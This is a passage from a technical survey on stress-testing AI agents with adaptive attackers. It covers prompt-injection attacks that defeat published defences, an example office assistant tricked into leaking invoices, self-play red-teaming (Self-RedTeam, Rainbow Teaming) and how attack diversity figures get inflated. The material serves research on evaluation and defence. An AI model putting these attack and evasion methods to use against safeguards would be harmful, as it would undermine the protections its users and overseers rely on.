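where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and the gap is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the two-parameter logistic model, with a discrimination of 1.73. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives such an attacker a 68% success rate against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equal, and 9% against a target that scores 80%.

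The curve describes a typical target, and safety training can move a model far from it. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median. The coefficients also depend on the four attack methods and the budget of 25 attempts, and a better method would shift the curve. MMLU-Pro is only a rough measure of skill at attacking, because that skill correlated more closely with the test's social-science questions than with its science and mathematics ones. The strongest commercial models were tested only as targets, never against each other, and all of them were more capable than every attacker.

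Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake people in general capability. The forecast assumes that human attackers would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and that they attack much as the automated methods do. The researchers acknowledge that people, unlike the four automated methods, carry what they learn from one attack to the next.

General capability doesn't explain the results in *Adaptive Adversaries* well. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Gemini beat GPT-5.4's total despite being the oldest of the three models. GPT-5.4 may have been less willing to attack. Jain and colleagues did not train their attackers to stop refusing, and they note that refusals limit what an attacker can find.

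An attacker's strength also depends on the software around its model. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote its own software for attacking or defending. Over 17,584 battles, success rates differed by up to 23.3 percentage points between attackers and 26.5 points between defenders. Reporting only the attacker's model therefore leaves out much of what determines the attacker's strength.

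### Knowledge of the defence and access

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested agents with various published defences against static attacks and against adaptive attackers, who revised their injections after seeing how the defended agent behaved. They took the highest attack success rate against each defence and averaged these rates across defences. The average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B.

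Part of that increase may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but ran the adaptive ones, which require more resources, on only 40 cases selected as vulnerable. The static attacks would probably also have done better on those 40, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Running both kinds of attack on the same cases would show whether it is.

In October 2025, researchers tailored their attacks to twelve published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

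An adaptive attack can still be weak. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks each of the agent's tool calls against fixed rules outside the model. Progent cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attacks, so a well-chosen adaptive attack should succeed at least as often. The lower rate suggests that the tailored attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a single hand-written template against a small model, and they present the result as one data point that leaves stronger attacks untested.

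A similar doubt applies to a defence that Jain and colleagues tried, which added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Attack success across six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, its wins fell from 23 in 90 battles to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 in 45. The attacker learned about the defence only through the defender's replies. An attacker that had read the added paragraph might have found a way around it.

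A test can be harsher or milder than reality depending on the access it gives the attacker. The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* read every reply and received feedback from the scoring code, whereas someone who emails the office assistant may learn only whether an invoice arrives. But an attacker who can run a copy of the same assistant can rehearse in private and send only the most promising message. Panfilov and colleagues found that choosing that message takes a separate skill. Which model rated the attacker's attempts made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted, but a more capable rater raised success when only the top-rated attempt counted. An attacker with the model's weights can also compute an effective input directly, which Narisetty and colleagues did not try against Progent.

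### What a security result must report

A low attack success rate applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a more general test its failure rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) warns that a run of 6,000 failed attempts doesn't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, they rule out a success rate above about 0.05% for attacks of the same kind, but not for those of a more capable attacker.

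An adaptive security result should therefore include the following:

- The goal and the success rule. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends stating what the agent must protect, what the attacker wants, which actions are allowed and what counts as success. For the office assistant, "wrote a reply containing the invoice" and "sent the invoice outside the company" are different results.
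- Both sides' set-up. This covers the model versions, settings and surrounding software, what each side remembers between attempts, and what the attacker knows and can see.
- The attempt budget and the stopping rule. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the budgets before the test and reporting success at each of them, so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards. It also cautions that the resulting curve describes the attacker and the judge as well as the model. Nguyen and colleagues add that the number of parallel searches and calls to helper models belong in the report, because equal numbers of responses can require very different amounts of computation.
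- A matched baseline. The tester should run unmodified requests or static attacks on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts.
- The verifier's errors for each agent. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on two systems, each of which truly fails half the time. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on each, the measured rates are 46% and 60%.
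- The number of trials per scenario, with margins of error. An overall rate can hide a scenario in which the agent fails half the time.
- Performance on ordinary work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations omit how often a defence blocks legitimate behaviour, and notes that stopping 95% of attacks is impractical if the defence also flags 40% of normal activity. In the competition that Jain and colleagues ran, the median team's defender gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests at the first attempt.

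## Self-play and adversaries that improve with the agent

A tester can strengthen an attacker by giving it a better model or more attempts. If the office assistant eventually resists the best available model with as many attempts as the tester can run, the tester can train the attacker. Training the attacker and the assistant against each other is called co-evolution. Self-play is the special case in which both are versions of one agent.

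During a test, only the attacker should learn. But developers retrain their agents between tests, and testers can use one group of trained attackers on many agents, so testers need to know how co-evolution can go wrong.

### How self-play produces harder opponents

In self-play, training makes the agent's winning moves more likely, and the improved agent then replaces its old opponent. The agent therefore keeps winning about half its games, whether or not it improves. This makes the results informative without any difficulty estimates, but it also means the win rate can't show progress.

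The best-known example of an autocurriculum with opposing teams is a game of hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Hiders and seekers moved around a simulated space with boxes, walls and ramps that they could push and lock in place. The hiders earned a reward while all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned one while they could see any hider. Neither team earned anything for using objects. The game went through six phases:

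1. Seekers learned to chase, and hiders learned to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and walls.
3. About 75 million games later, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. Some 10 million games after that, hiders locked the ramps far from the shelter before the seekers could reach them.
5. After about 270 million more games, seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter.
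6. Hiders learned to lock the boxes as well before building.

Each new strategy defeated the other side's old one, so that side had to find a better one. Box riding surprised the researchers because it relied on a quirk of the simulator that let an agent move a box while standing on it. An attacker trained for long enough may likewise find a defect in the test instead of a weakness in the assistant.

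### Beating the last version without improving

Winning against the previous version is weak evidence of progress. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play. Version 1 favours rock, version 2 learns to beat it with paper, version 3 favours scissors, and version 4 returns to rock. The cross-play matrix below shows the score of each row's version against each column's version, assuming each plays its favourite move about 80% of the time and a draw counts as half a win.

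| | Version 1 (rock) | Version 2 (paper) | Version 3 (scissors) | Version 4 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Version 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Version 3 | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Version 4 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |

Every version beats the one before it by 75% to 25%, yet version 4 plays exactly like version 1.

A single rating hides this. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a number R and predicts that A will beat B with probability

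1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Elo is the Rasch model in different units, with the opponent's rating in place of the scenario's difficulty. An agent that scores 75% against an opponent is rated 191 points above it. Versions 1 and 10 both favour rock, so version 10 will score 50% against version 1. But if each version scores 75% against the previous one and a tester rates it only by that match, version 10 ends up about 1,720 points above version 1, and Elo predicts that it will almost never lose to version 1.

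Fitting Elo to the whole matrix removes the false progress but adds another error. With only the first three versions, all the ratings are equal. Adding version 4, a second rock player, gives paper (version 2) another opponent to beat and puts it 44 points above rock and 88 above scissors (version 3). Elo then predicts that version 2 will score about 62% against version 3, but it actually scores 25%.

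Game-theoretic rankings use the matrix instead. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly random mixtures, where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), scores each player against an equilibrium mixture of opponents. Here that mixture is one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors, with versions 1 and 4 sharing rock's third. Every version scores 50% against it, and adding more copies of rock would not change these scores. Another method, α-Rank, models a population whose members keep switching to strategies that do better, and ranks each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it.

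When the opponents are scenarios, these rankings have the same flaw as the worst-case rule, because the equilibrium would put all its weight on one impossible mailbox. Testers should therefore check that the scenarios are valid first, and publish the matrix alongside any ranking based on it.

### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Researchers in evolutionary computation ran into these problems decades ago. *Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) studied simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved together. It proposed testing current individuals against the other side's ancestors, because results against current opponents can't show whether either side has improved. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) reproduced several failures in games so simple that players were just numbers. This made it possible to compare a player's performance against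 its current opponents with an external measure of its quality.

Cycling means going through the same strategies repeatedly while each step looks like an improvement. In Watson and Pollack's words, the population "chases its own tail". Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case, but the office assistant could also cycle. Suppose it learns to trust messages from known addresses, so the attacker starts sending from hijacked accounts. The assistant switches to trusting messages that quote a valid order number, and the attacker switches to stealing order numbers. If the assistant then returns to trusting known addresses, the attacker can return to hijacked accounts.

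Forgetting means losing an ability that current opponents no longer test. Suppose an assistant resists 95% of crude invoice requests in its first month of training. The attacker then switches to forged calendar invitations. Six months later, the assistant resists most of the invitations but only 60% of the old invoice requests, which it hasn't seen since the switch. Unlike cycling, forgetting doesn't require strategies that beat each other in a circle. A single assistant could resist both attacks, but this one's training stopped including invoice requests. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) identifies the same risk in a system where a "teacher" model chooses tasks on which a "student" fails. The teacher selects mastered tasks less and less often, so the student may forget how to do them.

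Disengagement happens when one side wins every time. If the attacker beats all 50 candidate versions of the assistant, the candidates all get the same score, which gives no basis for selecting one over another. The attacker learns nothing either, because all its variants succeed.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, produced disengagement in a small model with 25 "hosts" and 25 "parasites". Each host was a string of 100 zeros and ones, each parasite was two such strings, and the player with ones in more positions won. Parasites had an advantage because a position counted as a one if either string had a one there. Both sides improved at first. In a typical run, the parasites then won every contest from about generation 75 to 450, and random mutation returned both sides to the levels expected by chance, about 50 ones for hosts and 75 for parasites.

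Cartlidge and Bullock remedied this by giving a parasite the highest reward when the hosts still won 25% of the time. The two sides then stayed engaged, and both reached higher levels than before. Cartlidge and Bullock hand-picked the graphs they published, though they call them representative. Target bands for choosing training scenarios apply the same idea as this reward scheme.

Disengagement is easy to spot because the scores sit at 0% or 100%, but cycling and forgetting can go unnoticed without old opponents to test against. Bader-Natal and Pollack's *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* addresses the usual case, where there is no external measure of quality, and shows that arms races, disengagement and other failures produce different visual patterns. In *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, Yo and de Jong (2019) chose a problem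 small enough to run every possible test, so they could calculate how closely a candidate's score against its evolving tests correlated with its score on the full set. This can't be done for an office assistant, because nobody can list every possible message.

### A complete set of tests

De Jong and Pollack worked out how many opponents are enough to judge a group of agents properly in "Ideal Evaluation from Coevolution" (2004) and an earlier conference paper. In their account, a test distinguishes agent a from agent b if a gets a better result on it. A set of tests is complete for a group of agents if it makes every such distinction that any possible test could make.

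The conference paper by de Jong and Pollack, *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, has an example with three agents and three tests. Here it is with assistants and attacks, where 1 means that the assistant resists:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Assistant C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C is at least as good as A on every attack and better on one, so C dominates A. But B and C can't be ordered, because C resists attacks 1 and 2 while only B resists attack 3. Averaging the results would rank C first and hide its failure on attack 3. All three attacks are necessary. Without attack 1, for example, A and C would have the same results.

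A complete set of tests for n agents needs at most one test per ordered pair, or n(n − 1) tests. Ten assistants therefore need at most 90 attacks, even if billions are possible. De Jong and Pollack proved that comparing agents by dominance on a complete set gives the same result as comparing them on all the underlying qualities that matter. They assumed that an advantage in any quality always shows up in some test, and that a better test result always reflects an advantage in some quality.

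The necessary set can be very small. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* describes a version of the matchstick game Nim with 144 strategies. Merging those with identical results leaves six first-player strategies and nine second-player strategies. Two dimensions, built from five of the nine second-player strategies, are enough to describe how every first-player strategy performs.

The theorem guarantees that a small complete set exists but doesn't make it easy to find. The set is also complete only for the assistants it was built for, so a new assistant may require new attacks. If results vary from run to run, the tester needs many runs to establish each distinction. And a complete set, like the regret rule, can miss an attack that defeats every assistant, because that attack doesn't distinguish between them.

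### Archives, leagues and mixtures

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to save earlier attackers and bring them back in some share of the training games, so that an assistant that loses an old defence soon starts losing games. The difficulty is deciding which attackers to save. De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* describes an archive of agents and tests that can accept any detectable improvement without ever getting worse overall.

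A league adds opponents with different jobs. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained its main agents against current and past members of a large population. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter can find these without being good at the game in general, just as an attacker can exploit an AI agent without being good at the office work the agent does.

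The third approach is to train each new player against a mixture of earlier ones, as in Policy Space Response Oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. It calculates the equilibrium mixture of the current population, trains a best response to it and adds that response to the population. In rock-paper-scissors with pure strategies, a population that starts with only rock first adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play only paper, so the method adds scissors next. The equilibrium is then an equal mixture of all three. No strategy scores more than 50% against that mixture, so the search stops instead of returning to rock.

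### COvolve

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, applied this method to environments and the programs that act in them. GPT-5.2 writes both as Python code. One half of the system designs policies, such as a program that steers through a maze, and the other half designs environments meant to make them fail. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy designer writes several variations of an existing policy and keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
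2. The system runs every saved policy in every saved environment, 100 times each, and records the success rates in a matrix.
3. It finds the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result.
4. The environment designer writes several variations of the latest environment and keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, step 3 chooses the weights pᵢ that maximise

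minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ.

Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time in environment X and 30% in Y, and a second policy does the reverse. Choosing between them at random gives 60% in each environment, while either policy alone succeeds only 30% of the time in its worse one. The environment designer responds to this mixture of policies, but a new policy has to succeed in just one environment. It may therefore forget how to handle the others, and the system relies on the older policies for those.

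Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve on grid mazes with locked doors, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. The mazes grew from empty rooms to layouts with several keys and doors, and the roads filled with pedestrians and erratic drivers. Built-in checks rejected mazes and maps with no way through. Asking the model to write a policy directly for the hardest environment failed, so the intermediate steps seem to have been necessary.

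In the main runs, policies optimised for the newest environment did worse in earlier ones, and the mixture held up better. This evidence comes from one representative run per domain, with a second run in an appendix. Each run produces its own environments, so averaging across runs would mix different tests. In the main maze run, the latest policy also had the best average over all the saved mazes. A mixture's expected average is a weighted average of its members' averages, so no mixture can beat such a policy on average, and it can only protect against the worst case.

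The results on unfamiliar tests are also modest. On three standard mazes, COvolve's mixture and the latest policy alone both succeeded every time, while an equal mixture of all the saved policies succeeded 62% to 86% of the time. In a town that none of the driving policies had seen, COvolve's mixture succeeded 71% of the time, the latest policy 62% and the equal mixture 13%. With only two runs per method, the gap between 71% and 62% could be due to chance. Keeping every old policy isn't enough, since most of them are weak. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest using regret to control difficulty in future work.

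### Self-RedTeam

Language models can also play against themselves. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between attacking and defending. The attacker rewrites requests, trying to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious, and the defender answers them. Each role reasons in private before it writes, and both learn from the result.

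A separate judge model decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker earns a reward if it gets a harmful answer or makes the defender refuse a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the original intent, so it can't simply turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

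Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to train both sides. Suppose the judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1, the two sides' rewards are exactly opposed, and a plain refusal scores zero. If some request made the defender score below zero, the attacker would send it and the defender would do better to refuse, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, every answer therefore scores at least zero, which meets the theorem's definition of safety. But that definition relies on the judge's scores, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

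Self-play made Qwen2.5-14B 17.33% safer than training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The 17.33% closely matches the average relative improvement over 11 benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. More than half of it comes from one benchmark, where the attack success rate fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. The average improvement on the other ten is about 9%.

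Self-play's clearest gain was on disguised harmful requests. The original model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of them, the model trained on fixed attacks to 50.5%, and the self-play model to 37.2%. Self-play slightly lowered the share of disguised harmless requests that the model answered, from 98.8% to 96.9%. The model trained on fixed attacks had quickly become almost perfect against those attacks, so its training results did not reliably show how safe it would be against others.

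Training both sides also produced more varied attacks, since an attacker facing a fixed defender can keep using the same tactic as long as it works. Liu and colleagues compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a defender that never changed. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The self-play attacker used the equivalent of 4.6 equally common tactics, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker, which mostly used one.

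### Turning a trained population into a test

A population of trained adversaries can test agents outside it. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained simulated propaganda accounts against detectors that try to flag them. They used data from 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had taken down. The accounts chose the emotion, type and timing of their posts, and a fixed language model wrote the text. Some accounts started as copies of real campaign behaviour, some had already been trained to attract engagement, and others had already been trained to evade a fixed detector. From each starting point, accounts trained for evasion, engagement or both, which made nine groups. A tenth group copied real behaviour and never adapted.

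To guard against forgetting, each side sometimes trained on saved material from its opponent's past. Tian and Rizoiu then froze the results and ran all ten groups of accounts against all ten detectors. If M_kj is the share of accounts in group k that detector j misses, the difficulty of group k is

(1/10) Σⱼ M_kj.

Every group faces the same ten detectors, so these averages are comparable. But they depend on which detectors are included, and near copies would count more than once, like the second rock player. Each average also includes the detector that trained against the group. If that detector misses 10% and the other nine each miss 50%, the difficulty is 46% instead of 50%.

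Tian and Rizoiu used this measure to order the groups from easiest to hardest and trained one new detector on all of them. Some of their test results form a small cross-play matrix of F1 scores, which combine missed accounts and false alarms. Higher is better, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Detector trained on | Accounts that started as copies | Accounts pretrained for engagement | Accounts pretrained for evasion |
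|---|---|---|---|
| 12 archived campaigns | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Accounts that started as copies | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Accounts pretrained for engagement | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Accounts pretrained for evasion | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All ten groups, easiest first | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Each specialist does well against the kind of account it trained on. The engagement specialist has the highest such score, 0.86, but its opponents were the easiest, since even the detector trained only on archives scored 0.65 against them. These scores also don't measure how well a specialist does against other kinds of account. The copy specialist scores 0.75 against the kind it trained on but 0.31, well below chance, against accounts pretrained for evasion.

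The last row partly tests the final detector on familiar opponents, because that detector had trained on the same frozen accounts. The same is true of its miss rate against adaptive accounts, which was 15%, compared with 43% for the detector trained on archives. Real campaigns by actors absent from training are better evidence. On these, the final detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.62 for training on archives alone. Training on the same ten groups in random order gave 0.74, and starting with the hardest gave 0.67, so the order seems to matter too. A new evader trained against the finished detector evaded it at most 23% of the time.

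To build a similar test for office assistants, a tester would first freeze the attackers, so that every assistant faces the same ones. The frozen set should include attackers from early in training as well as the latest, because an assistant may have forgotten how to resist the old attacks. The tester would then hold some attackers out of all training. Holding out whole training runs is safer than holding out single snapshots, because neighbouring snapshots from one run may be almost the same attacker.

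Finally, the tester would run every assistant against every attacker and publish the full matrix of results, marking the held-out attackers. Five assistants, 12 attackers and 100 runs per pair require 6,000 runs and give each cell a standard error of at most five percentage points. The average of an assistant's row estimates how it does if all 12 attackers are equally likely, and the worst cell in the row indicates what someone who can choose among the attackers could achieve. As with an assistant's worst mailboxes, the tester should rerun that pair and report only the new result.

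## Diversity of scenarios and attacks

A test with 12 attackers covers little if all of them use the same trick. Testers therefore want diverse scenarios, but how diverse a set looks depends on what they count.

Suppose the office assistant trusts any message that quotes a real order number. An attacker finds a message that exploits this, and a language model rewrites it 1,000 times in four languages and three tones. All 1,000 versions work. Sometimes the assistant forwards the invoices, and sometimes it attaches them to a reply.

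| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Surface wording | 1,000 different messages |
| Scenario features | 12 combinations of language and tone |
| Agent behaviour | 2 ways of leaking the invoices |
| Underlying cause | 1 weakness |

One way to count causes is to repair a weakness and rerun the attacks. If the developer stops the assistant from accepting order numbers as proof of identity and all 1,000 messages then fail, the messages probably had a common cause. The repair has to be narrow, because a broad one, such as blocking all outgoing mail, would stop every attack regardless of its cause.

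Wording, features and behaviour are easier to count, so published figures usually rely on them. For example, CUA-SEE's 464 software operations are scenario features, and the 108 winning inputs in *Adaptive Adversaries* were distinct only in their text. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which generates scenes for industrial robots, cautions that distinct layouts don't necessarily require different capabilities.

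### Quality-diversity search

An ordinary search for the strongest attack tends to end with many versions of one attack. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the strongest attack of each kind. A common version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015:

1. Choose the features in which scenarios should differ.
2. Divide each feature into categories or ranges, so that the combinations form a grid of cells.
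3. Put some starting scenarios in their cells and score each one, for example by attack success rate.
4. Pick a stored scenario and change it slightly. This is called mutation.
5. Run the new scenario, score it and find its cell.
6. Store it if the cell is empty or holds a weaker scenario. Otherwise discard it.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the budget runs out.

For the office assistant, the features could be the claimed sender and the place where the attacker hides the request. Suppose the starting grid has these attack success rates:

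| | Message text | Attachment | Quoted thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 30% | 10% | empty |
| Colleague | 5% | empty | 15% |

The search picks the supplier message with the 30% success rate and moves its request into a quoted thread. The new version works only 20% of the time, but its cell is empty, so the search stores it. Next, the search picks this version and changes the sender to a colleague. The result works 40% of the time and replaces the 15% message. Finally, the search rewords the original supplier message and discards the new wording, which works 25% of the time.

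A search that kept only the single strongest attack would have discarded the message with a 20% success rate and might never have reached the one with 40%. Researchers call such intermediate results stepping stones. The search also raised coverage, the share of cells that are filled, from four in six to five in six, and increased the sum of the success rates in the grid, a common overall score, from 0.60 to 1.05.

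### Diagnosing a football policy

In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) applied quality-diversity search first to a football-playing policy and then to language models. The football work, published earlier as *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), targeted TiZero, which controls ten players in a simulated football match and had trained for 45 days on a large computer cluster.

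Each scenario set the starting positions of 20 players and the ball. The scenarios filled a grid of 8,160 cells, one for each combination of the ball's starting area (160 areas of the pitch) and a reference policy (48 versions of TiZero saved during training, plus three simple bots). A scenario's score was TiZero's estimated regret relative to the reference policy, based on how each performed from that position against TiZero. Each estimate averaged four runs of a short episode.

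From random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies. But in about 90% of the positions the search found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and the reference policies scored a goal about 70% of the time. If these figures come from the same four repeats used to select each position for the grid, some of the effect is luck, and new runs would give lower figures.

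The 8,160 cells don't represent 8,160 weaknesses. By watching the highest-scoring positions, the researchers identified habits such as these:

- passing to players who were clearly offside
- shooting into its own goal
- failing to tackle opponents who moved slowly
- shooting from narrow angles
- not passing to better-placed teammates

The grid recorded where the ball was, so people had to work out what went wrong. A habit like failing to tackle can show up almost anywhere on the pitch and therefore fill many of the grid's cells.

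### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) used the same kind of search to find prompts that make language models give unsafe answers. Its grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. At each step, the search picked a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells with weak attacks. A language model rewrote the prompt to fit the cell's category and then its style. A judge model compared the target model's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, and the search kept the prompt that produced the less safe answer.

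After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Both models are long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Success rates also depend on the judge. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, an automatic evaluator counted every prompt as successful, while human experts put the rate at 80% to 94%, depending on the model.

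The search files each prompt under its destination cell without checking that the prompt belongs there, so near copies of one strong prompt can fill cells with different labels. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded new prompts that were too similar to the ones they came from. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU, a measure of how much the prompts' wording overlaps, from 0.42 to 0.79.

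Separate searches can also find the same weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues ran 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B and retrained it on the prompts from 12 of them. The success rate of prompts from the three held-out searches fell from 92% to 0.3%. They then ran a new search against the retrained model, and 39% of the prompts from that search worked. The held-out prompts probably exploited much the same weaknesses as the training prompts, because both sets came from the same method used against the original model.

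### A successor for robots

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for scenes in which robots fail to follow written instructions. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. It repairs scenes that no longer fit the instruction, for example by moving a bowl back next to a plate.

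Q-DEG defines its cells by the robot model's internal activity at the start of a run, which it reduces to two numbers. Two scenes that look different but produce nearly the same activity compete for one cell. This measure is closer to agent behaviour than a list of scene features, although the two numbers capture only about half of the variation in that activity.

The score is the failure rate over four runs, except that a scene in which all four runs fail scores zero. This removes impossible scenes along with some hard but possible ones. If the robot handles a scene 25% of the time, it has a 32% chance of failing all four runs, which would give the scene a score of zero.

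### Co-Evolving Complexity

In some systems, the attacker produces variety without a grid. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained an attacker that sends units down a ten-lane board towards four defenders, which learn at the same time. For each unit, the attacker chooses a lane and 11 other traits, such as health and speed. If it can choose any whole number in the permitted ranges, about 5.8 billion different units are possible. Hill describes the result as an "effectively infinite stream" of new training data.

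After 500 training episodes, the attacker used a tactic called Tandem at least once in 98.2% of episodes. It used a second tactic, Flanking, in 94.0%, so at least 92.2% of episodes contained both. Episodes lasted 83 steps on average, which left room for more than one tactic, and they could still have differed in many other ways.

The figure isn't good evidence of a deliberate tactic either. Hill describes Tandem as a sturdy unit shielding a more damaging one behind it, but the counting rule only requires the attacker to send units into the same lane on two consecutive steps. An attacker that sent a unit into a random lane at every step would do this about 8.2 times in 83 steps. The trained attacker did it 8.01 times per episode. Flanking means sending units to both edges of the board within two steps. The random attacker would do this about 6.6 times, while the trained one did it 4.85 times.

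The real attacker had limited energy and may have sent fewer units. If it did, it must have favoured some lanes. Hill's tables don't include the number of units it sent, which would help settle this. They include results for an untrained attacker that used Tandem in only 6.7% of episodes, but it also chose its timing at random, and its episodes lasted only 19 steps.

The claim of endless novelty is untested. With billions of possible units, almost every episode can be new in its details, just as each of the 1,000 reworded messages was new. Hill doesn't count distinct worlds or test the defenders against attackers from other training runs, and the published curve of survival time is an illustration, not a plot of raw data. A cumulative count of distinct causes of defeat, taken every 100 episodes, would be better evidence. If that count stopped rising while the units kept changing, the attacker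 would be producing only surface variety.

### Measures of diversity and how to inflate them

Embedding distance is the most convenient measure of diversity. A model turns each message or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar items get similar lists. The tester then averages the distance between all pairs. Translating messages or adding irrelevant paragraphs can increase this average without revealing anything new about the agent.

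The average can also mislead. If a set contains 500 copies each of two messages that are a distance of 1 apart, the average distance is about 0.5. A set of 1,000 messages that are all 0.4 apart scores lower, even though it has no duplicates.

Counting groups of similar items doesn't solve the problem, because the count means little without the method used to form the groups. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sorted the same 3,139 prompts using two measures of distance and two grouping methods. The four combinations gave 463, 356, 167 and 10 groups. With 10 groups, 80.6% of the grouped prompts were in a group mainly about another topic, compared with 1.7% with 167 groups. A tester could therefore choose the method that gives the most groups.

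Cell coverage depends on the grid. Merging cells raises coverage, as does filing scenarios under unchecked labels. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies quality-diversity search to agents that use tools such as email and file storage, warns that an attacker could fill most of a grid by applying different styles to one sequence of tool calls.

For this reason, *T-MAP* also counts the distinct sequences of tool calls in successful attacks. Four simpler methods found between 1.2 and 12.8 sequences on average, but their prompts all had the same average embedding similarity, 0.52. Embedding similarity did not reflect the tenfold difference in the number of tool-call sequences. T-MAP found 21.8 sequences, with a similarity of 0.47.

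Counts of distinct failures can overstate variety. If the office assistant checks the calendar before leaking an invoice, the sequence counts as new even though the cause is the same. The count also rises with the number of successful attacks. About 37 of T-MAP's 64 final prompts succeeded, compared with 21 for the best simpler method. Both methods found about six distinct sequences for every ten successful final prompts, so T-MAP's higher count comes from more successes rather than more variety per success.

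Changes in agent ranking show whether new scenarios test something that the old ones didn't. Zhao and colleagues retrained a robot model, π0.5, on successful runs from three kinds of generated scene, then tested all four versions on standard tasks and on held-out scenes of each kind. These are the success rates:

| Test scenes | Original model | Retrained on random scenes | Retrained on failure-maximising scenes | Retrained on Q-DEG scenes |
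|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
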